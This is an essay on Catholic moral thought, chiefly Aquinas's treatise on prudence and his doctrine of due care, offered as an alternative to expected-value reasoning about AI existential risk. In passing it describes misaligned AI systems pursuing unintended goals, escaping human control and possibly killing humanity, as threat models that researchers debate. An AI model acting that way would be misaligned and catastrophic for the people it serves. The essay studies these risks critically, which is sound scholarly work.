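# Prudence and the Precautionary Principle in Catholic Moral Thought as an Alternative to Expected-Value Reasoning about AI Risk

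## Expected value, deep uncertainty and the Catholic sources

Expected-value reasoning is the standard method for choosing between options whose outcomes are uncertain. The person choosing lists the possible outcomes of each option, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the products, and picks the option with the highest total. Much of the debate about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and about the danger that it might kill or permanently disempower humanity, relies on this method.

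Catholic moral thought developed without expected-value reasoning. Catholic writers start from prudence, the virtue of reasoning well about what to do in a particular situation and then doing it. They also have old rules for people who are unsure of their duty. More recently, popes and Vatican offices have endorsed the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify inaction against threats of serious or irreversible harm. It isn't obvious that these together form a decision procedure, a sequence of steps that leads from what people know to a choice between options, and advanced AI is a hard case to test them on.

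### How expected value works, and where it runs out

Suppose a town can build a flood barrier for 2 million euros. Engineers estimate a 10% chance of a major flood during the barrier's lifetime, and a flood would do 30 million euros of damage. Without the barrier, the expected loss is 0.10 × 30 million, or 3 million euros. With it, assuming it works, the town loses only the 2 million it cost, so building is the better choice. If the chance of a flood were 5%, the expected loss without the barrier would be 1.5 million, and the town should not build it. The break-even probability is 2/30, or about 6.7%.

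The expected value of an option is p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …, where v₁, v₂, … are the values of its possible outcomes and p₁, p₂, … are their probabilities, which add up to 1. The values can be money, lives or anything else, as long as one scale measures them all. The calculation also requires some basis for the probabilities.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* distinguishes risk, uncertainty and ignorance. Under *risk*, people know the possible outcomes and can assign probabilities to them, as a town can for floods if it has a century of river records. Under *uncertainty*, they know the possible outcomes but have no meaningful and precise probabilities. For example, a town below the first dam of a new design knows that the dam may hold or burst, but has no record of similar dams from which to estimate the odds. Under *ignorance*, people don't even know all the possible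 outcomes, as when a factory releases a compound that no one has studied. "Deep uncertainty" means that people may know some of the outcomes but can't give them well-founded probabilities, so it covers the dam and many cases like the factory.

Anyone who wants to calculate an expected value can always supply a probability. One popular method is the principle of indifference, which gives every outcome the same probability when nobody knows better. If a dam will either hold or burst, each outcome gets 50%. But if "bursts" is split into "bursts slowly" and "bursts suddenly", the chance of disaster rises to two in three, though nobody has learned anything about the dam. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls the mistake of treating unknown probabilities as if they were known the tuxedo fallacy, after someone dressed for the casino who is actually in the jungle. He says it produces an "illusion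 of control".

Another difficulty is that a civilisation facing a single catastrophe can't rely on averages, as an insurer with thousands of similar houses can. Defenders of expected value fairly reply that the usual axioms behind the method don't require repeated choices, but those axioms still require a probability. In real cases, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article points out, people usually have some vague sense that one outcome is likelier than another, and a sound method should be able to use that.

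### The astronomical-stakes argument

The best-known use of expected value in this area multiplies a very small probability by a very large population. The philosopher Stefan Riedener (2021), in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, compares two possible futures. In one, humanity dies out this century. In the other, it survives for another billion years, with an average of 10 billion people alive at any time, each living a very good life of 100 years. A billion years spans 10 million such lifetimes, so the second future would contain 10 million times 10 billion people, or 10¹⁷.

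Now suppose some measure raises the probability of survival by one millionth of a percentage point. A percentage point is 10⁻², so a millionth of one is 10⁻⁸. Then

10¹⁷ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁹,

which is one billion lives. On this reckoning the measure is worth as much as saving a billion people for certain, and it beats a programme that would surely save a million people today by a factor of a thousand. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew the consequence in 2003: standard utilitarians should put all their efforts into reducing such risks. Riedener reports the argument but rests his own case on Aquinas, from whom he derives a strong duty to prevent extinction that does not depend on the size of the future population.

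The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on questionable inputs. Using the 10¹⁷ figure requires assuming that people who may never exist count as much as people who do, and that their value simply adds up. The 10⁻⁸ is also an assumption, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure it. Its sign matters as much as its size. If a research programme lowered the chance of survival by the same amount, say by speeding up a dangerous technology, the same arithmetic would give an expected loss of a billion lives. Decision theorists call it "fanaticism" to let a tiny probability of an enormous outcome override every ordinary consideration.

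### What expert estimates of AI catastrophe can support

Many numerical estimates of AI risk exist. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, the psychologist Julian Kauk (2026) reexamined the answers of 1,321 AI researchers to a 2023 survey that asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. In the flood example, the decision depended on whether the probability was above or below 6.7%, but this range extends to both sides of almost any threshold a policymaker might pick.

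Estimates of the probability of AI doom vary partly because people are answering different questions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates from 46%, for the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Many such estimates have no time frame. "Doom" may mean extinction, permanent loss of control, or something broader, and each forecaster has private assumptions about how AI will develop and how institutions will respond.

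More precise questions help, up to a point. The survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which ran in May and June 2026, defined a catastrophe as an AI-related event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the probability of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid, a fivefold difference that depends on one assumption about the next few years. The forecasters also disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into protective action before the death toll got that high, which is more a political question than a technical one.

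These two medians come closer than most published figures to what an expected-value calculation needs, which is the difference an option makes to the probability of disaster. Most surveys collect only estimates of the probability itself. Taken at face value, the gap of eight percentage points, applied to a tenth of roughly eight billion people, comes to about 64 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. But slow and rapid progress are states of the world, not options a minister can choose, and nobody has a comparable figure for an option such as a licensing law or a six-month pause.

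Better methods of consultation may not close the gap. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasoning and then revise. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the panel went through three rounds in late 2025. The experts' median scores for expected harm clustered around "substantial", but they disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes. For cybercrime, past cases can partly anchor an estimate. Misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend, has no historical base rates, and the experts disagreed more about it. IDM adds that many risk-governance frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That threshold is hard to apply without a reliable estimate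 of the probability.

Trusting the right expert would not remove the uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts made up about half of the total variation in their forecasts about AI, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the other half. Estimates from language models don't settle the matter either. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 models in November 2026. Their median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The estimates are close together, but 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the estimates are unlikely to be independent. The models probably repeat an average of what people have already written.

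The estimates still have some value. *The AI Risk Spectrum* defends subjective estimates as inputs to policy, and it is right that when many knowledgeable people give catastrophe a substantial probability, others have reason to take the danger seriously. But the average of these estimates, which a committed Bayesian would use to calculate expected value, depends heavily on who is asked and how, and nothing in past experience can show that it is about right. This is deep uncertainty, in which people can describe several of the bad outcomes and argue that they could happen, but have no well-founded probability to use in an expected-value calculation.

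### Which Catholic sources, and how much weight they carry

Catholic writing on the problem varies widely in authority. Even within the magisterium, the teaching authority of the pope and the bishops, not every teaching requires the same response from Catholics. Catholic Answers' *How to Weigh Church Teaching* quotes the Profession of Faith, which has three levels. Catholics believe with faith whatever the Church sets forth as divinely revealed. They firmly accept and hold what it proposes definitively on faith and morals. They give "religious submission of will and intellect" to other authentic teaching of the pope or the bishops, even where the teachers do not intend a definitive act. No pope has defined anything about precaution or AI, so teaching specific to those subjects belongs at the third level at most. One document can also contain teachings at different levels. The Catholic broadcaster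 EWTN explains that the weight of a papal teaching depends on its history and on what the pope intended.

Encyclicals, the letters in which popes teach the whole Church, are the most authoritative texts that deal directly with the matter. The two most important are Pope Francis's *Laudato si'* (2015), on the environment, and Pope Leo XIV's *Magnifica humanitas*, on AI. Leo signed *Magnifica humanitas* on 15 May 2026, and the press office released it ten days later with a short notice, the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). Doctrinal notes, such as *Antiqua et nova* (2025), on AI, come from Vatican departments and rank below encyclicals, even when a pope approves them.

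The authority of the Pontifical Council for Justice and Peace's *Compendium of the Social Doctrine of the Church* (2006), first published in 2004, is harder to determine. The council takes full responsibility for the content, but it warns that the texts it cites have "differing authority". Some are documents of Church councils or encyclicals, and others are papal speeches or papers from Vatican offices. Samuel Gregg, in *A Lost Opportunity*, complains that the council quotes an enormous range of these texts without distinguishing between them. The complaint is fair. A sentence from the Compendium has the same authority as its source, which readers have to look up.

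The Pontifical Council for Justice and Peace gives three criteria for the doctrinal weight of social teaching in general: the nature of the teaching, how independent it is of "contingent and variable elements", and how often the Church has invoked it. The second criterion matters a great deal for AI, because a pope's judgment of what current AI systems can do relies on technical reports that may be out of date within a year. A Catholic has more room to disagree with that judgment than with a norm that holds in any century, such as "Do not gamble with your neighbour's life".

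The Holy See, the central government of the Church, also sends diplomats to the United Nations, where they speak on subjects such as autonomous weapons. Their statements are good evidence of what the Holy See wants governments to do, but have only as much doctrinal authority as the teaching they repeat.

Thomas Aquinas (about 1225–1274) falls outside this ranking because he was a friar and theologian, never a bishop. Although the Church honours him as one of its Doctors, nobody is bound by an argument merely because he made it. Riedener says that there is no single Christian moral doctrine, and he chooses Aquinas as one of the most elaborate and influential exponents of Christian moral thought. Aquinas wrote nearly four centuries before mathematicians worked out a theory of probability. As Riedener remarks in a footnote, Aquinas "lacked the concept of expected value", so his work contains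 no hidden expected-value calculation.

A teaching's doctrinal rank measures how firmly the Church stands behind it, but doesn't show anyone outside the Church that it is true. The Pontifical Council addresses the Church's social doctrine to all people of good will and expects them to be able to accept it on rational grounds, so it is reasonable to judge its arguments on their merits. However, these texts were not written as a decision procedure. The council says the Church uses its social doctrine to guide and form consciences, not to organise society.

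### Five tests of a decision procedure

Judging them as one therefore requires an outside standard. The five tests below come partly from problems with expected value and partly from objections to precautionary principles collected in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article.

1. The procedure gives a verdict without numerical probabilities. Rough comparisons ("this is likelier than that") are allowed, since people often have good grounds for them. A procedure that stalls until someone produces a percentage will stall for as long as deep uncertainty lasts. Expected value fails here.

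2. It does not forbid every option. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strong precautionary principle, one that demands regulation wherever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, leads to paralysis, because regulating carries possible risks as well. In the case of AI, delay might cost medical advances, and a pause in one country might hand the lead to a less careful one.

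3. It separates credible threats from merely imaginable ones. A credible threat has evidence or sound argument behind it. The philosopher David Resnik suggests looking at such things as coherence, explanatory power, analogy and precedent, and he notes that a threat can be plausible even when people think it very unlikely to happen. Without some filter of this sort, anyone with a vivid imagination can veto anything.

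4. It treats like cases alike. If two dangers are equally grave and equally well supported, they should get the same treatment, whether they come from an AI model or a virus, and whether they arise from acting or from holding back. A procedure that fails this test will tend to give back whatever its user already feared.

5. People who disagree about ultimate values can use it. Decisions about advanced AI involve governments and companies whose members share no religion and no theory of the good, and who do not agree on whether unborn generations count. They need not all have the same reasons for accepting the procedure. But if one of its steps works only for someone who believes in natural law, or only for a utilitarian, the others will have no reason to accept the verdict.

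## How prudence reaches a decision in Aquinas

The classic Catholic account of how someone gets from facts to a choice is the treatise on prudence in Aquinas's *Summa Theologiae*, his textbook of theology. It spans questions 47 to 56 of the second half of the second part. Each question is divided into articles, in which Aquinas lists objections, gives his own answer, and replies to the objections.

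### Right reason applied to action

Much of the treatise comes from Aristotle. The *Nicomachean Ethics* describes *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, as a capacity to reason truly and act well where human good and harm are at stake. Aristotle separates it from science because science deals with things that could not be otherwise, and nobody deliberates about those. He also thinks practical wisdom takes experience. Someone who knows that light meat is easy to digest, but not which meats are light, will do a patient less good than someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome. This is why, in his view, young people can excel at geometry but not be practically wise.

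The idea reached Aquinas through his teacher, Albert the Great. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Practical Reason*, Albert wrote the first medieval Latin commentary on the whole of Aristotle's *Ethics* and treated prudence as a virtue of both intellect and character.

In *Question 47. Prudence, considered in itself*, Aquinas takes from Aristotle the definition of prudence as "right reason applied to action" (English Dominicans' translation, New Advent). Prudence belongs to reason because it involves inferring what may happen from the present and the past. To apply reason to action, people must know both general principles and the particular situation, and they must want the right things. Prudence is therefore also a moral virtue. Christian writers count it among the four cardinal virtues, along with justice, fortitude and temperance.

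Prudence guides the other three cardinal virtues, and good qualities can do damage without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003, last revised May 2026) gives the example of a desperado whose courage lets him do far more wicked things than a timid man could.

Aquinas follows Aristotle in asking for only as much certainty as the subject allows, and human affairs never allow enough to remove all worry. In New Advent's *Question 48. The parts of prudence*, he writes that prudence argues "sometimes from necessary premises, sometimes from probabilities, and sometimes from conjectures". His probabilities are closer to what an experienced person means by "that usually works" than to percentages, so prudence can at least start without numbers.

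### Counsel, judgment and command

Suppose a town runs short of water most summers. A firm offers to build a dam upstream with a new design that costs less than the usual kind but has no safety record.

Aquinas thinks practical reason has three acts. The first is *counsel*, or inquiry, in which the town council finds out what it could do: build the new dam, build a conventional one, install rainwater tanks, or mend the pipes that leak a fifth of the supply. The second is *judgment*, in which the councillors assess these options and settle on a plan. The third is *command*, in which they put the plan into effect by voting the money, appointing an engineer and giving orders.

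Command is the chief act of prudence because it is closest to action. A council that investigates well, judges correctly and then does nothing has only imperfect prudence. Aquinas makes the point by comparing prudence with craft. A carpenter who cuts a board crooked on purpose is a better carpenter than one who can't cut straight, but a council that knows the spillway is too small and opens the dam anyway is more imprudent than one that made an honest mistake.

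The acts also differ in how quickly they should be done. Aquinas quotes Aristotle's advice to be "quick in carrying out the counsel taken, but slow in taking counsel".

Being good at one act of prudence doesn't make someone good at the others. In New Advent's *Question 51. The virtues which are connected with prudence*, Aquinas notes that many people deliberate well but lack the sense to judge well. He therefore treats each skill as a separate virtue, with a Greek name from Aristotle. *Euboulia* is skill in deliberating, and *synesis* is good sense in judging ordinary cases.

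### What the eight parts contribute

Aquinas also divides prudence into eight parts, which he compares to the walls, roof and foundations of a house because a complete act of prudence needs all of them. He takes six parts from the late Roman writer Macrobius, one from Cicero and one from Aristotle. Five of them (memory, understanding, docility, shrewdness and reason) concern knowledge, and the other three (foresight, circumspection and caution) concern applying it. *The Summa Theologica* (1947 edition) gives each part its own article in question 49.

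*Memory* comes first because prudence relies on knowing what happens in most cases, which people learn only from experience. The council looks up how dry past summers were, how high the river has risen, and how far over budget the last big project went. The new design has no record, so the closest useful comparison is with other structures that were the first of their kind. Aquinas thinks people can train their memories, and recommends striking images, good order and frequent review, though a town would do better to keep an archive.

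*Understanding* here means a correct grasp of the starting points. A practical argument needs a general premise, such as "One should do evil to no man", and a premise about the case at hand. The understanding that Aquinas counts as part of prudence is a right estimate of the particular end, for example that this dam is for drinking water. If the councillors really want a monument, or a contract for a friend, all their later reasoning will serve that end instead.

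*Docility* is readiness to learn from others. Aquinas argues that practical matters vary without limit, so no one person can consider them all, certainly not quickly. He recommends listening especially to experienced old people, even when they can't prove what they say, and he thinks learned people need docility too. The council should ask hydrologists, engineers who have turned the design down, and the farmer who remembers where the water went in the last great flood. People fail at this when they are too lazy to ask for advice or too proud to listen to the advice they get.

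*Shrewdness* is the ability to see something quickly and for oneself. Aquinas borrows Aristotle's example of someone who sees that two men are friends and guesses that they share an enemy. At the council meeting, one member notices that every expert who vouches for the dam has worked for the firm that sells it. Shrewdness matters most when there is no time for long deliberation.

*Reason* is the skill of working out what one doesn't know from what one does. Aquinas says that God and the angels don't need it, because they see the truth at once. Human beings need it most in practical affairs, where the facts are least settled. The council needs it to connect three facts it already knows: the valley floor is limestone, water dissolves limestone, and the design puts more pressure on its foundations than older designs do.

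*Foresight* is the principal part of prudence, and the Latin *prudentia* gets its name from it. People use it to arrange present steps towards a distant goal. It concerns future events that people can still influence, since nobody can change the past. If the goal is a reliable water supply in thirty years, the plan has to cover how fast silt will fill the reservoir and who will pay for inspections after it opens.

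*Circumspection* means comparing the plan with the circumstances, because something good in itself may be wrong for the occasion. Aquinas's example is showing affection to win someone's love, which fails if the other person suspects flattery. Similarly, a dam that would suit most valleys may not suit one where the only road out runs along the riverbed.

*Caution* deals with the harm that comes mixed with good. It differs from foresight in being concerned with outside obstacles, and its aim is to avoid them or reduce the damage they do. If the council chooses the dam, it can exercise caution by building a larger spillway, installing a siren for the village downstream, and keeping the reservoir half empty through its first winter. Aquinas holds that caution can do only a limited amount about evils that rarely happen, which is a difficulty for anyone worried about unprecedented disasters.

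In Question 48, Aquinas assigns two parts of prudence, circumspection and caution, to command. But in New Advent's text of Question 53, where he discusses failures of prudence, he puts a lack of either under bad judgment. I take this to show that the same habits are useful at several stages of a decision, so the parts are not steps in a fixed order.

### Exceptional cases and public decisions

Aquinas adds another virtue, *gnome*, for situations that fall outside the ordinary rules. In his example, a man leaves property in someone's keeping and then turns out to be an enemy of the country. The usual rule is to return the property, but here that would be wrong. A person with *gnome* judges such a case by a higher principle.

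Suppose the gatekeeper of a town's dam has standing orders to keep its gates shut from May to September, to save water. One July night a freak storm fills the reservoir, and he can't reach anyone. He opens the gates because the orders exist for the townspeople's sake. Aquinas admits that only God can foresee every exception, though he thinks more discerning people can deal with more of them. He offers no test for telling a real appeal to higher principle from an excuse, and people who want to break a rule will usually think their own case is exceptional.

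Aquinas also extends prudence from private life to government. He holds that it concerns the common good as well as a person's own, partly because nobody does well for long in a household or state that is doing badly. In New Advent's *Question 50. The subjective parts of prudence*, he gives rulers the larger share of political prudence because they make the laws, but he gives their subjects a share too. People who obey orders still act by their own free will, so they have to obey intelligently. He compares the ruler to a master craftsman and the subject to a workman. Aquinas had a king in mind and thought monarchy the best form of government, though he accepted other forms as rightful. In a town that elects its council, the same people act partly as rulers and partly as subjects.

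### How decisions go wrong

Three of the main failures each correspond to one of the three acts. Haste, or "precipitation" in the Dominicans' translation, is a failure of counsel. A person who deliberates properly moves from reason to action through steps that Aquinas lists as memory, intelligence, shrewdness, reasoning and docility. A hasty person skips these steps, as the mayor does if he signs because the firm's discount ends on Friday.

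Aquinas considers the objection that slowness can be as bad as haste, because the chance to act may pass. He doesn't deny this, but replies that haste is more directly opposed to good counsel, since slowness at least resembles it. Elsewhere he says counsel should be neither too slow nor too quick. This amounts to a mild preference for delay, which would not excuse a council that commissioned studies every year while people went without water.

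Thoughtlessness undermines judgment. The council has the geologist's report, but nobody reads the pages about the limestone. Command fails through inconstancy when people drop a good plan because something more attractive comes along. The councillors had agreed to keep the reservoir half empty for the first winter, but they abandon that plan because a full reservoir would bring in summer visitors.

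Negligence also affects command, but it can occur without temptation. In New Advent's *Question 54. Negligence*, Aquinas explains that something hinders the inconstant person, while the negligent person lacks a prompt will. The council would be negligent in this sense if no member objected to hiring a dam inspector but, for lack of a prompt will, they never hired one.

Other faults look like prudence. The most important is craftiness, the use of false or counterfeit means. In New Advent's *Question 55. Vices opposed to prudence by way of resemblance*, Aquinas says craftiness is a sin even when the end is good. Councillors who hide the geologist's report because they sincerely believe the dam will save lives are being crafty. He calls carrying out such a scheme guile, or fraud when people use deeds instead of words. In question 56, *Of The Precepts Relating To Prudence*, he adds that biblical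 law rightly forbids guile and fraud where they do other people an injustice, as in slander or theft.

Aquinas also warns against excessive worry about the future. He says that every concern has its season, and that a farmer who worries about the grape harvest in summer is doing so too early. Someone could use this against people who worry about distant technological dangers, but Aquinas also quotes Augustine with approval on the early Christians who stored supplies because a famine threatened. The right time to worry about a danger is when there is useful work to do on it, which for a slow problem may be decades before the harm. A council makes the farmer's mistake if it spends the spring debating what to do when the concrete wears out in eighty years and forgets to plan the first inspection.

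Aquinas thinks that passion ruins prudence, whereas people can lose a science by forgetting it. He cites the warning in Exodus that bribes blind even the wise. A councillor with shares in the firm may remember every fact about the dam and still misjudge it.

### How this differs from maximising

Expected-value reasoning can serve any goal. A burglar can list the houses on a street, multiply each likely haul by the chance of getting away with it, and pick the house with the highest result. Aristotle calls this kind of skill cleverness and says it is admirable only if the aim is good. Aquinas allows that people speak of a "prudent robber", but he calls the robber's prudence false.

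For Aquinas, natural reason supplies the basic ends of action through a grasp of first moral principles that he calls *synderesis*. These ends are fixed, and prudence looks for the means to them, which vary endlessly with people and circumstances. People who disagree about ends therefore won't settle the matter by being more prudent. The town can use prudence to decide because almost everyone agrees that people should have water and be safe from drowning.

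The second difference is that prudence excludes some means before any weighing starts. Aquinas says finding an evil means to a good end, such as robbing people to give alms, is not good counsel. He compares this to reaching a true conclusion from false premises.

Suppose that publishing the hidden report would force the town to spend €2 million on extra work to remove the weakness in the foundations. The planners guess that the weakness has a 1% chance of causing €100 million of damage, an expected loss of €1 million. If they count only money, hiding the report saves an expected €1 million. On Aquinas's account, the council should never have done this calculation, because concealment was not an acceptable option.

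A defender of expected value could fix this case by adding a heavy penalty for deceit or by excluding the deceitful option beforehand. If the planners exclude it beforehand, a prohibition rules out the deceit and the calculation only ranks the remaining options, which is close to the order Aquinas follows. He still needs a list of forbidden acts, which the treatise on prudence doesn't contain. Most of that list has to come from his account of justice.

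Prudence then looks among the remaining options for a fitting means, one that suits both the end and the circumstances. This partly resembles maximising, since Aristotle's wise person aims at the best that action can achieve, and Aquinas says that prudence prefers a greater good to a lesser one. But neither puts every good on a single scale and adds up the total. The council can judge that safe drinking water matters more than summer visitors without saying how many visitors a litre is worth. If the conventional dam and the rainwater tanks are both fitting, prudence might not rank them, and the council can reasonably choose either.

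### Does prudence only say "do what a wise person would do"?

Critics have long complained that virtue ethics gives no guidance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* reports the objection that the theory's only clear principle is to act as a virtuous person would. Aristotle saw the problem himself, writing that if someone asks which medicines to take, it is true but useless to answer "whatever a doctor would prescribe".

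The best-known modern reply comes from the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse. As Yu explains, she holds that every virtue yields an instruction, such as "act honestly", and every vice a prohibition. The Stanford Encyclopedia article adds that the list of vices is usefully long and includes being irresponsible, short-sighted and incautious. But Duclos argues in *Virtue Ethics and Action Guidance* that Hursthouse undermines the practical guidance she wants from the virtues by trying to ground them outside any particular culture.

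Catholic University of America's *Precipitation as a kind of imprudence* suggests that people who find "be prudent" too general should look at the different kinds of imprudence. By Aquinas's lists of these, a council fails if it ignores the record of past projects, consults only people with a stake in the answer, hides an unwelcome report, or approves a safety plan and never assigns anyone to carry it out. These standards are easier to check than "do what a wise person would do," because an outsider could find most of these failures in the minutes and accounts without being wise or knowing anyone who is.

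But following the lists doesn't settle the decision. Two councils could take the same steps and read the same reports, and one might build the dam while the other refused. Aquinas doesn't say how strong the evidence against a design must be before a council should reject it, or when counsel has gone on long enough. This is a problem for treating like cases alike, because an outsider can't easily tell a difference of judgment from a prejudice. McElreath (2018), in *Contemporary virtue ethics and action-guiding objections*, distinguishes at least four kinds of objection about guidance, and a reply to one need not answer the rest. With the lists, Aquinas can meet the objection that prudence is empty, but they are much less help against the objection that it leaves hard cases open.

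Even applying a clear rule takes judgment. Hibbs points out that Aquinas never assumed it was simple to classify particular cases under rules. Defenders of virtue ethics argue, with some justification, that rival theories also need judgment to apply their rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia article, utilitarians and believers in moral rules often agreed on general principles but still disagreed on controversies in medical ethics. The article also concedes that nobody has yet given a detailed account of practical wisdom.

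The source of that judgment is a bigger difficulty for new technology. Aquinas and Aristotle both say that it comes from long experience, and both tell the inexperienced to trust their elders. That is good advice for ordinary dams, but nobody has the relevant experience when a dam is the first of a new design. An engineer who has built forty of the old kind may be confident for reasons that no longer apply.

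## Rare dangers and the duty of due care

Lack of experience with new technology is a serious problem for prudence. Aquinas holds that people have to go by what happens "in the majority of cases" and argue about the future from the past, but nobody has experience of a danger that has never struck. Someone who reasoned only in this way would predict every year that humanity would survive the next one, and the prediction would be correct every year except the one before humanity died out.

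Aquinas addresses a similar difficulty when he discusses caution. An objector argues that nobody can take precautions against every possible evil, and that prudent people don't attempt the impossible. Aquinas replies that reason can grasp the evils that happen often, so people can avoid them or at least lessen the damage. Other evils happen "rarely and by chance", and they are infinite in number, so reason can't grasp them and nobody can take precautions against them. A prudent person can still prepare for surprises in general, so as to suffer less from them.

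This advice is sensible for a town. A town can't list every freak accident, but a siren, a few boats and a store of clean water will help in many of them, and that is clear without estimating any probabilities. The advice is no use against extinction, because there would be no survivors whose suffering it could reduce.

However, Aquinas excuses people from guarding against rare evils because there are too many to consider. That is a good reason to ignore a threat someone has merely dreamed up, but a much weaker reason to ignore a particular danger once someone has explained how it would come about. When the geologist reports that the valley floor is limestone, the council has one specific danger to think about instead of an endless list. Prudence could then deal with an unprecedented danger if people had some way of reasoning about it other than counting past cases.

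### Chance, or the nature of the thing

Aquinas suggests such a way in *Whether the consequences of the external action increase its goodness or malice*, an article from an earlier part of the *Summa*. If people foresee that an action may lead to many evils and do it anyway, those evils make the action worse. Unforeseen consequences count when they follow "from the nature of the action and in the majority of cases", but not when they follow "by accident and seldom".

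Aquinas takes one of his examples from Exodus, which prescribes death for a man who ignores a warning to shut in an ox that has gored before, if the ox then kills someone. He says the victim's death follows from the nature of the cause, and that the law supposes the owner foresaw it. He also discusses consequences that depend on other people's choices. He says a gift of alms is still good if the poor man who receives it uses it to sin, but a preacher deserves credit for his hearers' good deeds because they follow from the nature of his words.

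Whether an AI catastrophe would be a chance event depends on the kind of catastrophe. If a software fault happens to coincide with a power cut at a hospital, the resulting deaths are bad luck. If a company releases a system that gives expert help to anyone who asks, and someone uses it to make a weapon, the company looks more like the preacher than the almsgiver. Misalignment is the hardest case. People who worry about it argue largely from the kind of systems developers are building. They say these systems pursue goals that nobody can reliably specify or inspect, and may become more capable than the people overseeing them. If that description is right, loss of control would follow from the nature of the systems, as goring follows from the nature of the ox. Sceptics reply that the description is wrong, or that engineers will correct the faults as they appear. They may be right, but the two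 sides can argue about this with evidence even without a record of past catastrophes.

Aquinas's distinction does not cover harms that follow from the nature of a thing but are still uncommon, because he pairs "nature" with "majority" and "accident" with "seldom". Water dissolves limestone by nature, yet perhaps only one in twenty dams built on limestone would fail. AI catastrophe may well be such a harm, since many people who think it could follow from the nature of the systems also think it will probably not happen.

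### Killing without meaning to

Aquinas's discussion of homicide fills part of the gap. In the article after *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense*, he asks whether someone who kills by chance is guilty of murder. He does not count a killing by pure chance as a sin, because it is neither intended nor voluntary. But someone who fails to remove a cause of death that he ought to remove is "in a sense guilty of voluntary homicide". This can happen when he is doing something unlawful, or doing something lawful without due care, the care people owe to anyone they might unintentionally harm. Someone who does a lawful thing with due care is not guilty, even if a person dies.

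Aquinas's example of carelessness is Lamech, who in a traditional Jewish commentary on Genesis kills a man after mistaking him for a wild beast. Lamech didn't mean to kill anyone, and most hunting trips end without a human death. Aquinas still finds him guilty, because he did not take enough care. This test looks at what Lamech ought to have done before he acted, so it suits an unprecedented danger much better than a rule about what happens in most cases.

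Aquinas doesn't say how much care is due, but his account of self-defence comes closest to a standard. He argues that one act can have two effects, such as saving the defender's life and killing the attacker, and that the act can be lawful if the defender intends only the first and uses no more force than necessary. This is the origin of the doctrine of double effect. Riedener draws three considerations from it: the expected goodness of the intended result, the expected badness of the foreseen evil, and whether people could get the good without the evil. Riedener adds the word "expected". Aquinas compares the force used with what the defence requires, and people can often make that comparison without probabilities.

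Weiss (2017) reads Aquinas more strictly. He argues that Aquinas rules out causing any foreseen or foreseeable deaths of innocent people, whether or not anyone intends them. If so, no benefit could justify releasing an AI system that would foreseeably kill bystanders. But it is hard to see how a town could build a road under this rule, since some people will foreseeably die using it. Whichever reading of Aquinas is right, a procedure for public decisions needs a milder rule than Weiss's.

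### Why extinction would be a moral failure

Riedener applies due care to the survival of the human species. He published a revised version of his argument in Roser, Riedener and Huppenbauer's essay collection *Effective Altruism and Religion* (2022). In both versions he gives three reasons why it would be gravely wrong for humanity to cause its own extinction, and he notes that people can accept some without the others.

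He begins with humanity's natural end, or purpose. Aquinas thinks people can learn part of God's plan from their natural inclinations, which include staying alive, having and raising children, and seeking the truth about God. Aquinas defends celibacy for individuals but thinks humanity as a whole has a duty to continue. Extinction would violate that duty and permanently end every other human good. Riedener admits that not all Christians have thought this way. Saint Paul wished that everyone were celibate like him, and the Cathars, a medieval sect, thought procreation was evil.

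Extinction caused by a technology humanity could not control would also show pride, which Aquinas considers the most serious of sins. Proud people claim powers that God has not given them, and decisions about life and death belong to God. Humanity would have overestimated its mastery and so decided the fate of perhaps quadrillions of possible people. Those quadrillions recall the astronomical-stakes argument, but Riedener doesn't need them, because killing everyone now alive would be presumptuous enough. A more serious problem is that accidents also happen to humble and careful people, so pride can explain what is wrong with recklessness without showing that every risk is reckless.

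Riedener's remaining reason is the value of humanity. For Aquinas, human beings are God's image because they are the only bodily creatures who can know God. Without them, the physical world would lose a whole kind of goodness. Riedener contrasts this with standard utilitarianism, on which a world of flourishing societies differs only in degree from a world containing one lizard enjoying the sun. The argument gives extinction special importance without relying on the number of future people.

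Riedener concludes that avoiding the risk is a perfect negative duty, a strict duty not to do a certain kind of wrong. People can't make up for breaking it by being generous elsewhere, just as a driver can't make up for speeding through a crossing by giving money to a hospital. Distance in time doesn't weaken it either, since an act that will kill someone in a thousand years is as wrong as one that will kill someone next month. But the duty has limits that a simple utilitarian calculation lacks. Christians may not lie, steal or kill to reduce the risk of extinction, however much good they expect to come of it.

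The argument covers less of the AI problem than it seems to. Riedener limits it to cases in which humanity dies out through its own actions and no non-human intelligence takes its place. He lists AI among the dangers, but many people fear that AI systems would kill everyone and then carry on by themselves. He leaves that case for another occasion, and even asks whether the cosmos might become more valuable if a more perfect form of reason lived in it. The first two reasons still seem to apply, because the species would end, and through machines it had failed to control. The third depends on whether a machine could know God, and few Thomists would grant that it could. Riedener also sets aside disasters that people would survive, such as a permanent loss of control over their own future.

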